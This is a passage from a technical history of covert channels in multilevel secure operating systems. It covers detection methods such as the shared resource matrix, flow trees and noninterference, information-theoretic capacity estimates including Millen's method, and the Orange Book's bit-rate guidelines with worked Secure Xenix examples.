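A P in the matrix does not tell the analyst which calls to make in which order. Kemmerer and Porras (1991), in *Covert flow trees*, introduced a diagram that produces those sequences. The analyst starts from a goal, such as "a channel through the in-use set", and breaks it into smaller goals until each branch ends in a call or fails. Some goals require all of their branches to succeed and others only one. For the four calls above, the tree looks like this:

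- Send a bit through the in-use set (both of these):
  - Change the in-use set: Open.
  - Detect the change (either of these):
    - Directly, with a call that returns the in-use set: none of the four does, so this branch fails.
    - By inference (both of these):
      - Make a call that consults the in-use set and changes another attribute: Lock, which changes "locked".
      - Detect the change in "locked": File-locked returns it.

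Reading along the successful branches gives the sequence Open, Lock, File-locked, which the channel above uses. Some trees contain loops. For example, a receiver could try to detect the change in "locked" by calling Open, which changes the in-use set and so returns the search to its starting point. The analyst therefore limits how many times the search may repeat a loop.

The lecture slides for UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) work through a similar system with an Unlock call and a call that reports whether a file is open. They build the tree for the "locked" attribute. A sender can change the attribute with Lock or Unlock, and a receiver can detect the change with File-locked or by trying to open the file and checking whether that worked. Together, the four resulting sequences let a high process signal to a low one.

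In Kemmerer's matrix, the route through Open was marked L, for legal. In the UC Davis version, however, the Lock call does not check for write access, so a high process can lock a low file that it has no right to change. The tree lists the ways a signal can travel, but the analyst must still check each one against the policy.

### Flow analysis and its false alarms

Another approach is to examine the text of a specification or program statement by statement. The statement "a := b" moves information from *b* to *a*. A conditional such as "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from *v* to *w*, because anyone who sees which value *w* received learns something about *v*. The analyst gives every variable a security level and requires that information flow only to variables at the same level or higher. Each statement yields a formula. For "a := b", the formula is that the level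 of *a* must be at least the level of *b*. The analyst runs a theorem prover on all the formulas and examines by hand any it cannot prove.

Syntactic information-flow analysis is easy to automate, and analysts can apply it to one function at a time. It finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it examines, but in practice it also reports many harmless flows.

False alarms arise because the variables inside a TCB have no fixed levels. The National Computer Security Center gives an example from Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX with mandatory controls. The call *msgget* finds or creates a message queue. One process's argument can change the queue's "mode" field, which can affect the result another process receives. To prove this flow legal, the analyst must show that the result's level is at least as high as the argument's. That proof fails because the levels depend on which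 processes make the calls. But the code checks for write access before changing the field and for read access before using it in a reply. These checks prevent every illegal flow, but the syntactic analysis does not take their meaning into account.

The Center reports that when analysts applied one of these tools to SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, they could not prove 68 formulas. Only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels, so about four in five alarms were false. It also reports that a different tool, Ina Flo, flagged 117 illegal flows in a 20-line program, and all but one were false. Two cases with different tools don't give a general error rate, but each false alarm takes an analyst time to check. The SCOMP team had to trace each failed formula to a line of the specification and then to the code that implemented it.

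Developers at several laboratories built flow tools, but Millen recalls that people used them only a few times. The tools analysed formal specifications, which he says no real programmer liked to write. Analysts preferred Kemmerer's matrix because they could fill it in from a summary of a system's commands, although Millen did not recommend doing so. The matrix also avoids a major source of false alarms, since the analyst does not have to assign levels to internal variables. However, analysts cannot use it to show that a single call is secure on its own, which makes functions added later harder to analyse.

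Code may contain covert channels even if its specification passes flow analysis. The SCOMP developers compared their code with its specification, carefully but informally, and found that a significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the specification, including code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. Developers considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could still serve as storage channels.

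### Searching the source code

In 1990 Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran published a method that starts from the source code and takes its meaning into account. The analyst works out which kernel variables each system call can alter or view, even when two names refer to the same variable. According to the UC Davis slides, a call that always sets a variable to the same value does not count as altering it, because a sender cannot use it to choose a signal. A variable counts as viewable if a receiver can tell at least two of its states apart, even without seeing it directly. For example, if the kernel returns *z* = 1 when *y* is 0 and *z* = 0 otherwise, a process that receives *z* can tell whether *y* is 0.

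The analyst applies the mandatory policy last, once the files or message queues at both ends of a flow and their levels are known. This avoids the false alarm in *msgget*. The analysis also shows where in the code the kernel alters or reveals each variable, so developers know where to add delays, audit code and missing access checks.

Applying the method by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years of skilled work. Jingsha He and Virgil Gligor then automated much of it in a tool that examines all the flows visible to user programs and separates legal flows from illegal ones. Using the tool on another system may require a new parser for that system's programming language and a new description of how the system enforces its policy.

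The National Computer Security Center used this tool to test how much an analyst misses by relying on documentation. It built a shared resource matrix from the Xenix manuals for a file's mode, its lock and the table of open files, then compared the matrix with the tool's analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half the relevant calls for the mode and a third of those for the file table. For the calls found in the manuals, more than half the matrix entries lacked an R or an M.

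This is strong evidence against relying on manuals alone, though it covers only three variables in one system. It is weaker evidence that the tool finds every channel, because the comparison had no independent list to check against. Gligor was also the main author of the Center's handbook and a co-inventor of the method it favoured. The Orange Book did not require a source code search at class B2, but the Center recommended one.

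### Two methods on one design

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both the shared resource matrix and a version of noninterference to the high-level design of Honeywell's Secure Ada Target, a forerunner of the LOCK kernel. According to UC Davis, the team built the matrix by hand from a flow analysis of the design and found two channels, one using the security level assigned to an object and the other using the object's type.

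The slides also show how a noninterference proof fails on the design. Suppose two states are identical except that a high object exists in one of them. A low process may not read that object, so the states look alike to it. When the low process tries to create an object with the same name at its own level, the attempt succeeds in the state where the name is free and does nothing in the other, so the resulting states no longer look alike. The design therefore fails the step consistency condition of the unwinding theorem.

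The system does not report to the low process whether the object was created, but the process can test for it by giving itself permission to use the object, writing a 1 to it and reading it back. If it reads the 1, the high process had not created an object with that name. If it reads nothing, the name was already taken. Hiding the error delayed the leak but did not prevent it, as with the shared disk in the previous section.

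A failed noninterference proof can give the analyst a pair of states and a command that distinguishes them, which is close to a working attack. The matrix gives only an attribute and the calls that touch it, but it works on informal descriptions, while noninterference needs a formal specification or source code. The Center thought noninterference suited the isolation of trusted processes better than kernels with many shared variables. It also credited noninterference with avoiding false alarms, despite the "formal flows" that Millen recalled. Haigh and colleagues concluded with criteria for an ideal analysis tool.

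### Potential and real channels

Each of these methods can flag potential channels that nobody can use. In UNIX, for example, the calls that read and write files both run the same internal function, which behaves differently depending on the mode they pass to it. Analysing that function by itself reveals flows that occur only in write mode, which a process reading a file can never cause.

A call may also change the variable a channel uses, but not in the way the channel requires. To signal by filling the table of open files, a process must take up entries in it. The UNIX call *fork*, which creates a new process, changes the table only by increasing a count in existing entries, so it cannot help fill the table.

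Whether a call can send a signal may also depend on the state of the system. If the named file does not exist, the *creat* call reduces the number of free inodes, the records UNIX keeps about files. If the file exists, *creat* empties it, which frees disk space but does not change the number of free inodes. A sender signaling through the number of free inodes must therefore use a name that no file has.

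An analyst shows that a potential channel is real by finding a sequence of calls that works on the running system. The Center said this was still done manually even with He and Gligor's tool, but was not especially laborious. There are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows that user programs can observe.

### Why the list may be incomplete

Kemmerer claimed that his method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel, but said it cannot guarantee this. The matrix can include only attributes that appear in the description, and his own example gained new ones as the description became more detailed. The English description had no attribute for the result that File-locked returns, but the formal specification did. The English description also gave the in-use set no maximum size. A real program would limit its size, so a sender could fill the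 set and signal through the resulting error. Running code also has side effects that no description of the call mentions. For instance, the system changes its page tables when an instruction needs a page that is not in memory.

The assumptions behind the analysis can also exclude channels. Kemmerer assumed a single processor, with one process active at a time and no interruptions during a call. This excludes the channel described earlier, in which two processors compete for the path to memory.

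In May 2026, UC Davis still taught the shared resource matrix, flow trees, flow analysis and noninterference as the ways to detect covert channels. Its slides call the matrix method "comprehensive but incomplete" because it does not specify how to identify the shared resources or the operations that use them. The method can therefore be used at any stage of development, but its results depend on the stage.

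The Center said that source-code analysis can potentially find all storage channels except those caused by hardware. A complete search would also have to cover processor instructions and the registers that programs can see, but the Center reported in 1993 that analysts had done little practical work on hardware. The tools of that time were not designed to find timing channels. For these, the Center advised developers to consider every independent source of timing in the system, including the processor and input and output devices.

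Evaluators can estimate the speed only of channels that have been found. A system may therefore meet a limit in bits per second on every known channel and still leak data faster than that through an undiscovered one.

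## How fast a covert channel can leak: estimating capacity

The Orange Book requires the developer to determine the maximum speed of every covert channel found in a search, either by measurement or by engineering estimate. Most decisions about how to handle a channel depend on that number.

The Orange Book calls this number the channel's maximum bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels – Here to Stay?*, objected to the term. In communications engineering, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies, which is only one of the factors that determine capacity, the number an evaluator needs. For a continuous signal of bandwidth *W* and average power *P*, with background noise of power *N*, the capacity is *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*), so a wide but noisy band may carry very little.

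### Bits per use

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, measures information by how hard a symbol is to predict. Let *X* be the symbol a sender puts into a channel, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability of each possible value. The average information in a symbol, its entropy, is

*H(X)* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A symbol that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 carries one bit, but one that is 0 in 99 cases out of 100 carries only 0.08 bits on average, because the receiver could nearly always have guessed it.

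Now let *Y* be what the receiver observes. Noise may leave the receiver partly unsure what the sender sent, and the conditional entropy *H(X|Y)* measures this remaining uncertainty. The information that gets through is the difference, called the mutual information:

*I(X;Y)* = *H(X)* − *H(X|Y)*.

No information is lost if the observation always identifies the symbol, and none gets through if the observation is unrelated to the symbol, because *H(X|Y)* then equals *H(X)*.

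The sender cannot reduce the noise but can choose how often to use each symbol. The capacity is the largest value of *I(X;Y)* over all such choices. Shannon proved that codes can come arbitrarily close to capacity with an arbitrarily low error rate, and that no code can reliably exceed capacity. Such a code may be long and complicated, but whoever writes a Trojan horse can prepare it in advance.

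These definitions give capacity in bits per use of the channel, or bits per observation in Millen's 1987 work on capacity and noninterference. Converting this to bits per second requires knowing how often the receiver observes the channel. If it observes too often, most observations carry little information because the sender has usually had no time to act between them. Rare observations may each carry a lot, but there are few of them per second.

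Millen expected that analysts could do much of the work on a formal specification, keeping running times as symbols and filling in measured values at the end. He advised them to separate the activity of other users that the attacker might control from the activity that analysts could treat as a random load. He also predicted that methods practical enough for real systems would not be easy to develop.

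### Symbols that take unequal times

In many covert channels, one symbol takes longer to send than another. Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, gave the example of a low user playing chess against the computer. The program replies in 1 millisecond if nobody else is playing and in 2 milliseconds if somebody is. A high user can send a 0 by not playing and a 1 by playing.

If the sender uses both symbols equally often, a bit takes 1.5 milliseconds on average, which gives 667 bits per second. The sender can do better by using the quick symbol more often. To find the best possible rate, count the messages that fit into a given time. Let *N(t)* be the number of different messages lasting exactly *t* milliseconds. Each one starts either with a 0, leaving *t* − 1 milliseconds for the rest, or with a 1, leaving *t* − 2. So

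*N(t)* = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

The counts *N(t)* for 1 to 6 milliseconds are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. As *t* grows, the ratio of each count to the previous one approaches *x* = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. Choosing one of *N(t)* messages conveys log₂ *N(t)* bits, so the rate approaches log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per millisecond, or 694 bits per second. In the best code, about 62% of the symbols are 0s. Each symbol then carries slightly less than one bit, but takes only 1.38 milliseconds on average.

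The same argument works for any set of symbols. If they take times *t*₁ to *t_k*, the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the positive solution of

*x*^(−*t*₁) + … + *x*^(−*t_k*) = 1,

and the best code uses symbol *j* with probability *x*^(−*t_j*). This is Shannon's theorem, but Moskowitz and Miller found a gap in his sketch of the proof. He defined capacity as the limit of (log₂ *N(t)*)/*t*, which doesn't always exist. If the symbols take 2 and 4 milliseconds, for example, no message lasts an odd number of milliseconds, so *N(t)* keeps dropping to zero. They followed an earlier definition by Krause that ignores such gaps, and gave a simpler proof for it.

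They also showed that capacity depends on the number of symbols. Suppose a reply normally takes 100 milliseconds and the sender can delay it by 10. With those two symbols, the capacity is about 9.5 bits per second. If the sender can also delay the reply by 20 milliseconds, 30, and so on without limit, the capacity rises to about 26 bits per second. An analyst who assumes that each signal is a plain 0 or 1 can therefore greatly underestimate a timing channel's capacity.

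### Millen's finite-state method

In a storage channel, the time a symbol takes often depends on the symbol before it. The sender can leave the shared variable alone if it already has the right value, but otherwise must spend time changing it. In 1989 Millen published a method for estimating the capacity of such channels, which the National Computer Security Center adopted in its handbook. The method assumes that there is no noise and that only the sender and receiver are running. Under these assumptions, most channels of practical interest need a model with only two states, because the state of the variable depends only on the last bit sent.

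Call the states 0 and 1, and name the four possible times as follows:

- *a*, to stay in state 0;
- *c*, to go from state 0 to state 1;
- *b*, to go from state 1 to state 0;
- *d*, to stay in state 1.

Let *N*₀(*t*) be the number of messages of length *t* that start in state 0, and *N*₁(*t*) the number that start in state 1. Sorting the messages by their first symbol gives two equations:

*N*₀(*t*) = *N*₀(*t* − *a*) + *N*₁(*t* − *c*)

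*N*₁(*t*) = *N*₀(*t* − *b*) + *N*₁(*t* − *d*).

In the long run both counts grow at the same exponential rate, so one can write *N*₀(*t*) = *A*₀*x^t* and *N*₁(*t*) = *A*₁*x^t*. Substituting these and dividing by *x^t* leaves

*A*₀(1 − *x*^(−*a*)) = *A*₁*x*^(−*c*)

*A*₁(1 − *x*^(−*d*)) = *A*₀*x*^(−*b*).

Multiplying the two equations together removes the unknown constants:

(1 − *x*^(−*a*))(1 − *x*^(−*d*)) = *x*^(−(*b* + *c*)).

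The capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the largest solution. Exactly one solution is above 1, because as *x* increases from 1, the left side rises from 0 while the right side falls from 1.

### The inode table channel

The Center applied the method to Secure Xenix running on an IBM PS/2 Model 80, a personal computer of the late 1980s. UNIX systems keep the inodes of files in use in a fixed-size table. The sender signals a 1 by making sure the table is full and a 0 by making sure it has room. The receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file.

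On this machine, trying to open a file takes 12 milliseconds, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds. For every bit, the processor also switches from the sender to the receiver and back, and each switch takes 3 milliseconds. These figures give the following four times.

| Table before | Bit sent | What the processes do | Time, including 6 ms of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
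| Full | 1 | Receiver tries to open a file and fails | 18.0 ms |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens one, then closes it | 18.4 ms |
| Has room | 0 | Receiver opens a file, then closes it | 18.2 ms |
| Has room | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver tries to open one and fails | 30.0 ms |

The receiver closes its file after reading a 0 so that the table is ready for the next bit. With the full table as state 0, the equation becomes

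(1 − *x*^(−18))(1 − *x*^(−18.2)) = *x*^(−48.4).

The solution is *x* = 1.03356, which makes both sides of the equation about 0.202. Its base-2 logarithm is 0.0476 bits per millisecond, so the capacity is 47.6 bits per second. The handbook gives the correct capacity but misprints the root as 1.003356346, with an extra zero after the decimal point. That root would give a capacity of less than 5 bits per second.

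### Averaging the times instead

In 1988 Tsai and Gligor had published a simpler formula:

*B* = *b* / (*T_r* + *T_s* + 2*T_cs*).

Here *T_s* is the average time to set the variable, *T_r* is the average time to read it and prepare for the next bit, and *T_cs* is the time for one process switch. The factor *b* allows for the encoding and is usually 1. For the inode table, *T_s* is 3.05 milliseconds and *T_r* is 12.1, so the formula gives 1,000/(12.1 + 3.05 + 6) = 47.28 bits per second. This is less than 1% below Millen's result.

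The formula averages the four times in the table, which gives 21.15 milliseconds here, and counts one bit per interval of that length. If the message is random, with 0s and 1s equally likely, the channel passes through each of the four cases equally often, so two programs could reach this rate without any special code. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the capacity. The bound is close to the capacity for the inode table because three of the four times are nearly equal, so a better code would add little.

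### An error in the handbook's second example

The Center's other example is the upgraded directory channel, in which the low process receives a bit by testing whether it can remove a directory. The handbook gives 0.512 bits per second by Millen's method and 0.572 by the averaging formula. These can't both be right, because capacity is the highest rate any code can achieve, and equally likely bits achieve 0.572.

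The scan of the handbook held by the Defense Technical Information Center includes the diagram with the timings, so it is possible to check the calculation. A failed attempt to remove the directory takes 3,020 milliseconds, and a successful one takes 180. Creating the directory again takes 260, creating a file 30, and deleting a file 22. Adding 6 milliseconds of switching gives these times:

| Directory before | Bit sent | Time |
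|---|---|---|
| Holds a file | 1 | 3,026 ms |
| Holds a file | 0 | 468 ms |
| Empty | 0 | 446 ms |
| Empty | 1 | 3,056 ms |

The average is 1,749 milliseconds, so the formula's figure of 0.572 is correct. Millen's equation is

(1 − *x*^(−3026))(1 − *x*^(−446)) = *x*^(−3524).

The handbook prints the root as 1.00051598, which satisfies the equation. But 1,000 × log₂ 1.00051598 is 0.744, not 0.512, so the mistake is in the last step. The writers may have used the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm, although that gives 0.516, which doesn't exactly match the printed figure. A retyped copy of the handbook online repeats 0.512 but omits the diagram. The rate quoted earlier for this channel, about half a bit per second, should be about three quarters of a bit per second.

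The corrected figure can be checked by working out the code that achieves it. The best code sends a 1 about one time in five, because a 1 takes over three seconds and a 0 less than half a second. Each symbol then carries about 0.73 bits instead of 1, but takes 987 milliseconds on average instead of 1,749. Dividing 0.73 bits by 0.987 seconds again gives 0.74 bits per second.

Neither rate is high enough to cause alarm, but the error makes the two methods appear to agree on both channels in the handbook. The Center warns that they do not always agree, saying that their results differ by at most 20% when a 0 and a 1 take similar times to send, and that Millen's method gives the higher figure when the times are not similar. In the corrected directory example, Millen's method gives a capacity 30% above the formula's result.

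The gap between the formula and the capacity matters most when a developer has slowed a channel by delaying an error message, which makes one symbol much slower than the other. The Center does not explain why the failed removal takes three seconds, though such a delay is a plausible reason. If the failed removal took 30 seconds, the formula would give about 0.066 bits per second, but the capacity would be about 0.15. A developer relying on the formula would underestimate the remaining capacity by more than half.

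### Noisy channels

Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, studied the simplest case of noise from other users, in which a processor serves a high queue and a low queue in turn. Every job takes one unit of time, or tick. The receiver submits a job and gets the result after one tick if the high queue is empty and after two if it is not. The sender submits a job to send a 1 and nothing to send a 0.

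If an honest high user submits a job while the sender is trying to send a 0, the receiver waits two ticks and records a 1. The receiver cannot mistake a 1 for a 0, because other users cannot remove the sender's job. This is called a Z-channel because a diagram of the possible outcomes looks like the letter Z.

Suppose a 0 gets through with probability *p* and turns into a 1 with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Both the information and the time per symbol now depend on how often the sender uses each symbol, so capacity in bits per tick is the largest value of the mutual information divided by the mean time. Maximising the two separately would give the wrong answer. Moskowitz and colleagues reduced the problem to a single equation. If the quick result takes *t*₁ and the slow one *t*₂, the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the positive solution of

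*x*^(−*t*₂) + *κx*^(−*t*₁) = 1, with *κ* = *p* · *q*^(*q*/*p*).

Without noise, *κ* is 1 and the equation is the same as Shannon's. Noise makes *κ* smaller, which reduces the contribution of the quick symbol. If the two symbols take one and two ticks, the equation becomes *x*² = *κx* + 1, which has the solution *x* = (*κ* + √(*κ*² + 4))/2. The table shows the capacity for several noise levels and the rate in bits per second if a tick is 10 milliseconds.

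| Chance that a 0 arrives as a 1 | *κ* | Bits per tick | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.694 | 69.4 |
| 10% | 0.697 | 0.493 | 49.3 |
| 25% | 0.472 | 0.338 | 33.8 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.180 | 18.0 |
| 90% | 0.039 | 0.028 | 2.8 |

Even when nine out of ten 0s are misread, the channel carries nearly 3 bits per second, because a quick result still means that the sender submitted nothing. The best code sends a 0 about 62% of the time on a quiet machine, and Moskowitz and colleagues proved that this share falls only to 1/*e*, or about 37%, as the noise approaches its maximum.

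They found the same channel in a token ring, a network in which computers pass a token around a loop and may transmit only while holding it. Suppose the ring has three stations, at low, medium and high security levels, and each link takes time *t*. The token returns to the low station after 3*t* if nobody transmits. If the medium station sends the high one a message, which the policy allows, the token returns after 6*t*. The medium station can therefore signal a 0 to the low one by staying silent and a 1 by sending a message. Its genuine messages to the high station add noise, which again can only turn a 0 into a 1.

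Capacity also depends on how the receiver uses the channel. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, analysed a channel in which a reply takes one tick, or two if the sender interferes, plus a random delay caused by other users. The receiver stops waiting after two ticks and records a 1. It can send a new query either every two ticks or as soon as the last reply arrives. Both strategies carry the same number of bits per query, but the second wastes no time after a quick reply. On a machine with no other users, the first has a capacity of 0.5 bits per tick and the second 0.694, the figure Millen had found for the noiseless case. An evaluator who analysed only the first strategy would underestimate that capacity by more than a quarter.

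### What evaluators assume

The Center told developers to ignore noise when estimating a channel's maximum speed. Tsai and Gligor had found that other processes can reduce the speed of typical channels by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on the type of system and how busy it is.

The evaluator must also assume that synchronising the two processes takes no time. Real programs need time to synchronise, but they agree privately on the method, so the evaluator cannot predict how long this will take. Any error from this assumption makes the estimate too high.

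Developers must also base the estimate on the fastest system calls that work in the channel. Between about ten and forty calls can change or reveal a typical UNIX covert channel variable, and a Trojan horse would pick the quickest usable ones. The UNIX call *chsize*, for example, is faster when it enlarges a file than when it shrinks one, but a channel that signals by freeing disk blocks cannot use the faster operation because enlarging a file frees no blocks. Using the faster operation's speed would make the estimate too high, and developers might then add longer delays than necessary and slow the system for everyone.

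The time for a process switch is hard to measure because other processes may run in between. The Center recommended keeping the number of processes small, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times, and using the smallest value. Results also depend on the processor, disk, caches and memory size. For example, the same calls take longer on a machine with less memory, because it has to move more data to and from disk. Developers therefore had to report the configuration and make their measurements repeatable, so that evaluators could check them.

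An estimate made this way is a worst case for one channel, used in one way on one machine. The same operating system will leak faster on faster hardware. The Orange Book let developers of B2 and B3 systems use informal estimates like Tsai and Gligor's. For class A1 it required formal methods, which the Center interpreted as Millen's method or another based on information theory. Millen's method gives the true maximum. It also requires the analyst to write out every step of the channel, so two parties are less likely to disagree about what they are timing.

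### Several channels at once

A system usually has more than one covert channel, and a Trojan horse can use several together. A *creat* call that makes a new file, for example, takes an entry in the table of open files as well as an inode, so a single call can affect two channels.

The Center distinguished two ways to combine channels, serial and parallel aggregation. In serial aggregation, the processes use several variables one after another. The sender can set them all before handing over the processor, so the switching time is spread over several bits. In parallel aggregation, the processes use several channels at the same time, and the total rate can be close to the sum of the separate rates. To estimate the effect, the Center suggested setting the switching time to zero in both cases and, for parallel channels, also adding the rates.

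For the inode table channel, removing the 6 milliseconds of switching from each of the four times raises the capacity from 47.6 to about 67 bits per second. Ten such channels used in parallel could leak about 670 bits per second, although each one alone would be rated below 50 bits per second. The Orange Book did not require or recommend that developers consider such combinations, but the Center advised doing so, especially when assessing the threat where a system would be used.

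### Channels that run out

A transient channel transfers a fixed amount of data and then stops working. For instance, a sender might signal by using up a supply of identifiers that the system does not reissue until it restarts. Capacity calculations normally apply only to channels that can run indefinitely. Over an unlimited time, the average rate of a transient channel is zero, however much it leaks before it stops.

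The Center warned against ignoring a transient channel that can leak a large volume of data before it stops, and said that developers must analyse and handle such a channel like any other. It did not say how large the volume must be, or over what period to calculate the rate. A channel that leaks 10,000 bits in its first second and nothing afterwards averages 10,000 bits per second over that second, but less than 3 bits per second over an hour.

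## The Orange Book's bit-rate limits

Once a developer has estimated a channel's speed, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The Orange Book offered three figures as guidance, 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second, but a system did not have to meet any of them to earn a rating.

### Evaluators and accreditors

The Department of Defense (1985) traces the Orange Book to a task force that began work in 1967 on protecting classified data in shared computers. After a workshop in 1978, the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, started drafting criteria for judging how far such a computer could be trusted. In January 1981 the Department set up a Computer Security Center (later the National Computer Security Center), which turned the drafts into the criteria published in 1983 and evaluated products against them. In December 1985 the Department made a revised version a mandatory standard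 for all its branches.

The criteria sort systems into seven classes, from weakest to strongest D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Mandatory policy begins at B1 and covert channel analysis at B2. A1 has the same security features as B3 but requires formal verification of the design.

Manufacturers applied to have their products evaluated. The Center's team received the design documents, the source code and access to a working system, and tested the product against each requirement. For a class in division B, the team had to devise at least fifteen attempts to defeat the product's security, and each member had to do at least thirty hours of hands-on testing. The minimums for A1 were twenty-five attempts and fifty hours. The team then published a report with the rating, but gave details of any weaknesses only to the manufacturer and to government staff who needed them.

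Evaluators had to rate the product without considering who would use it, for what data or in what building. An accreditor, whom the Department called a Designated Approving Authority, decided whether a particular site could use the system for classified work. The accreditor considered the evaluation report, the users' clearances, the sensitivity of the data and the physical security of the site, so a highly rated product could still be unsuitable for a particular job.

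### What each class required

The requirements on covert channels build up from class to class.

| | B2 | B3 adds | A1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Storage channels | Timing channels | Formal methods, though informal ones may be used to find timing channels |
| Speed | The maximum for each channel found, by measurement or engineering estimate | The same for timing channels | Formal methods |
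| Audit | The ability to record events that could serve a known storage channel | An alarm when suspicious events accumulate, and action to stop them if they continue | Nothing |
| Design documents | The results of the analysis, the trade-offs in restricting channels, the events to audit, and the speed of any storage channel whose use the audit cannot detect | Nothing specific to channels | Nothing specific to channels |
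| Test documents | Results showing how well the measures to slow channels work | Nothing | Nothing specific to channels |
| Justification | None | None | A reason for every known channel that remains |

The B3 alarm covers all kinds of security events, not just those connected with covert channels. The audit rule mentions only storage channels, even at B3 and A1, where developers must also search for timing channels. The National Computer Security Center later interpreted the B3 requirements to mean that developers must document every timing channel too.

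A1 comes closest to making a channel's existence grounds for refusing a rating, because the developer has to justify each channel that remains. But the Department did not say what counts as an adequate justification or tie it to a bit rate.

*DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the differences between the 1983 and 1985 texts, records only one edit to the covert channel analysis requirement, which removed the bold type from the words "covert channels" in one place. Other changes had some bearing on the subject. The 1983 text required the B3 alarm only to notify the security administrator, while the 1985 text also required it to stop suspicious events that continued. The 1985 text also required developers to submit their test procedures along with their test plans and results, and added a sentence making accreditors ultimately responsible for specifying the security of the systems they approve.

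The revisers kept the three bit-rate figures but changed the numbers in the next guideline, which covers how many security levels and categories a system should support.

### The three figures and their reasons

The figures appear in a short guideline in Part II of the Orange Book, which contains explanation and advice, while the requirements for each class are in Part I. Its premise is that slow channels are less of a threat than fast ones. Slowing a channel below a certain rate often slows the system for legitimate users too, so developers have to balance leakage against performance. The Department of Defense wanted to give them an idea of which rates were too high.

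The Department called any channel faster than 100 bits per second "high", and said that systems holding classified data at several levels should not contain one. It chose this rate because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if data could leak as fast as a common device normally displayed it.

Under the Orange Book, covert channels below 1 bit per second were "acceptable in most application environments". The Department of Defense reasoned that every multilevel system has some slow channels deeply embedded in its design, and that reducing them further could be very expensive.

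**0.1 bits per second.** The Department conceded that some systems could not eliminate every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. It said that auditing these channels would not affect performance and would let administrators detect and deal with a serious leak. It therefore recommended that, wherever possible, the TCB be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. It did not explain why the threshold for auditing should be a tenth of the acceptable rate.

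A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take less than three minutes to leak at 100 bits per second, about four and a half hours at 1 bit per second, and nearly two days at 0.1 bits per second.

The Orange Book's reasons for these limits do not depend on the value of the leaked data. The figure of 100 bits per second comes from the speed of a terminal, and the figure of 1 bit per second comes from the performance a system would lose if its channels were fixed. If terminals had run ten times faster, the same argument would have set the "high" mark at 1,000 bits per second, even though the data would have been just as sensitive.

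### Requirement and recommendation

Part I requires that the developer "shall" search for channels and determine their speeds, but Part II recommends only that a system "should" not contain fast ones. As written, the criteria would allow a B2 rating for a product with a storage channel of several thousand bits per second, provided that the developer had found, measured and documented it and met the audit rule.

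The figures may not have been purely advisory in practice. Each class's requirement for covert channel analysis refers the reader to the guideline, so an evaluator might reasonably expect a developer to follow it or explain why not. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center warned that its policy on covert channel speeds could change and might not be current in its handbook, and told readers to ask for the current version. Evaluators may therefore have applied a stricter or looser policy than the published one. However, the Center also wrote in the handbook that the criteria were the only measure of compliance.

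The two parts also differ on auditing. The requirement covers known storage channels of any speed but no timing channels. The guideline covers both types, but only above 0.1 bits per second. For example, a storage channel that carries one bit a minute falls under the requirement but not the guideline.

### Two limits, b and B

The Center's handbook restated the guideline as a policy with a lower limit, *b*, of 0.1 bits per second and an upper limit, *B*, of 1 bit per second. It told developers to treat channels as follows:

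- Above *b*, remove the channel wherever possible.
- If it cannot be removed, slow it to *B* or less whenever possible.
- Audit any remaining channel that is faster than *b*.
- Ignore any channel slower than *b*.

The Center's rules are stricter than the Orange Book for a channel of 0.5 bits per second. The Center would remove it if possible, whereas the Orange Book treats it as acceptable in most settings. The Center's rules don't use the "high" mark of 100 bits per second, so they treat a channel of 90 bits per second the same as one of 900.

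The rules also set no absolute maximum bit rate, because they require removing or slowing a channel only where possible. The Center acknowledged that secure systems might contain channels faster than *B* and storage channels that nobody could audit.

It also acknowledged that the two values were "not justified based on any specific policy". It treated *b* and *B* as outside the scope of the Orange Book and recommended that accreditors set them according to the threats at each site. Developers still had to document how they had removed channels or slowed them to an acceptable speed.

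### Four channels under the rules

The Center's own measurements make it possible to follow the rules through in each band.

The channel through process identification numbers can carry between 10 and 500 bits per second on most systems. A rate above 100 bits per second is "high", and a multilevel system should not include a channel that fast. Assigning the numbers in random order has almost no effect on performance and can reduce the rate to a negligible level. If the new rate is below 0.1 bits per second, no further action is needed under the guideline. If there are too few numbers for random assignment to hide the signal, the developer can also delay the calls that read them.

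The inode table channel on Secure Xenix runs at 47.6 bits per second, between the Orange Book's limits of 1 and 100. Giving each security level its own part of the table would close the channel but could leave entries unused. To avoid this, a developer could instead delay the error that appears when the table is full, aiming for 1 bit per second. By the averaging formula of Tsai and Gligor, a delay of about 2 seconds is enough. By Millen's method, the channel would still have a capacity of about 2.5 bits per second with that delay, and reaching 1 bit per second would take a delay of about 6.3 seconds. Because only A1 requires a formal method, a developer can need a delay three times as long there as at B2 or B3 to meet the same limit. With either delay, the channel is still faster than 0.1 bits per second and should be auditable.

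The upgraded directory channel has a capacity of about 0.74 bits per second. Under the Orange Book's guideline, a channel between 0.1 and 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings but should be auditable. Under the Center's rules, the developer must first consider removing the channel by adopting the Multics rule for deleting directories. Because that would break existing UNIX programs, the developer can argue for keeping the channel and auditing it.

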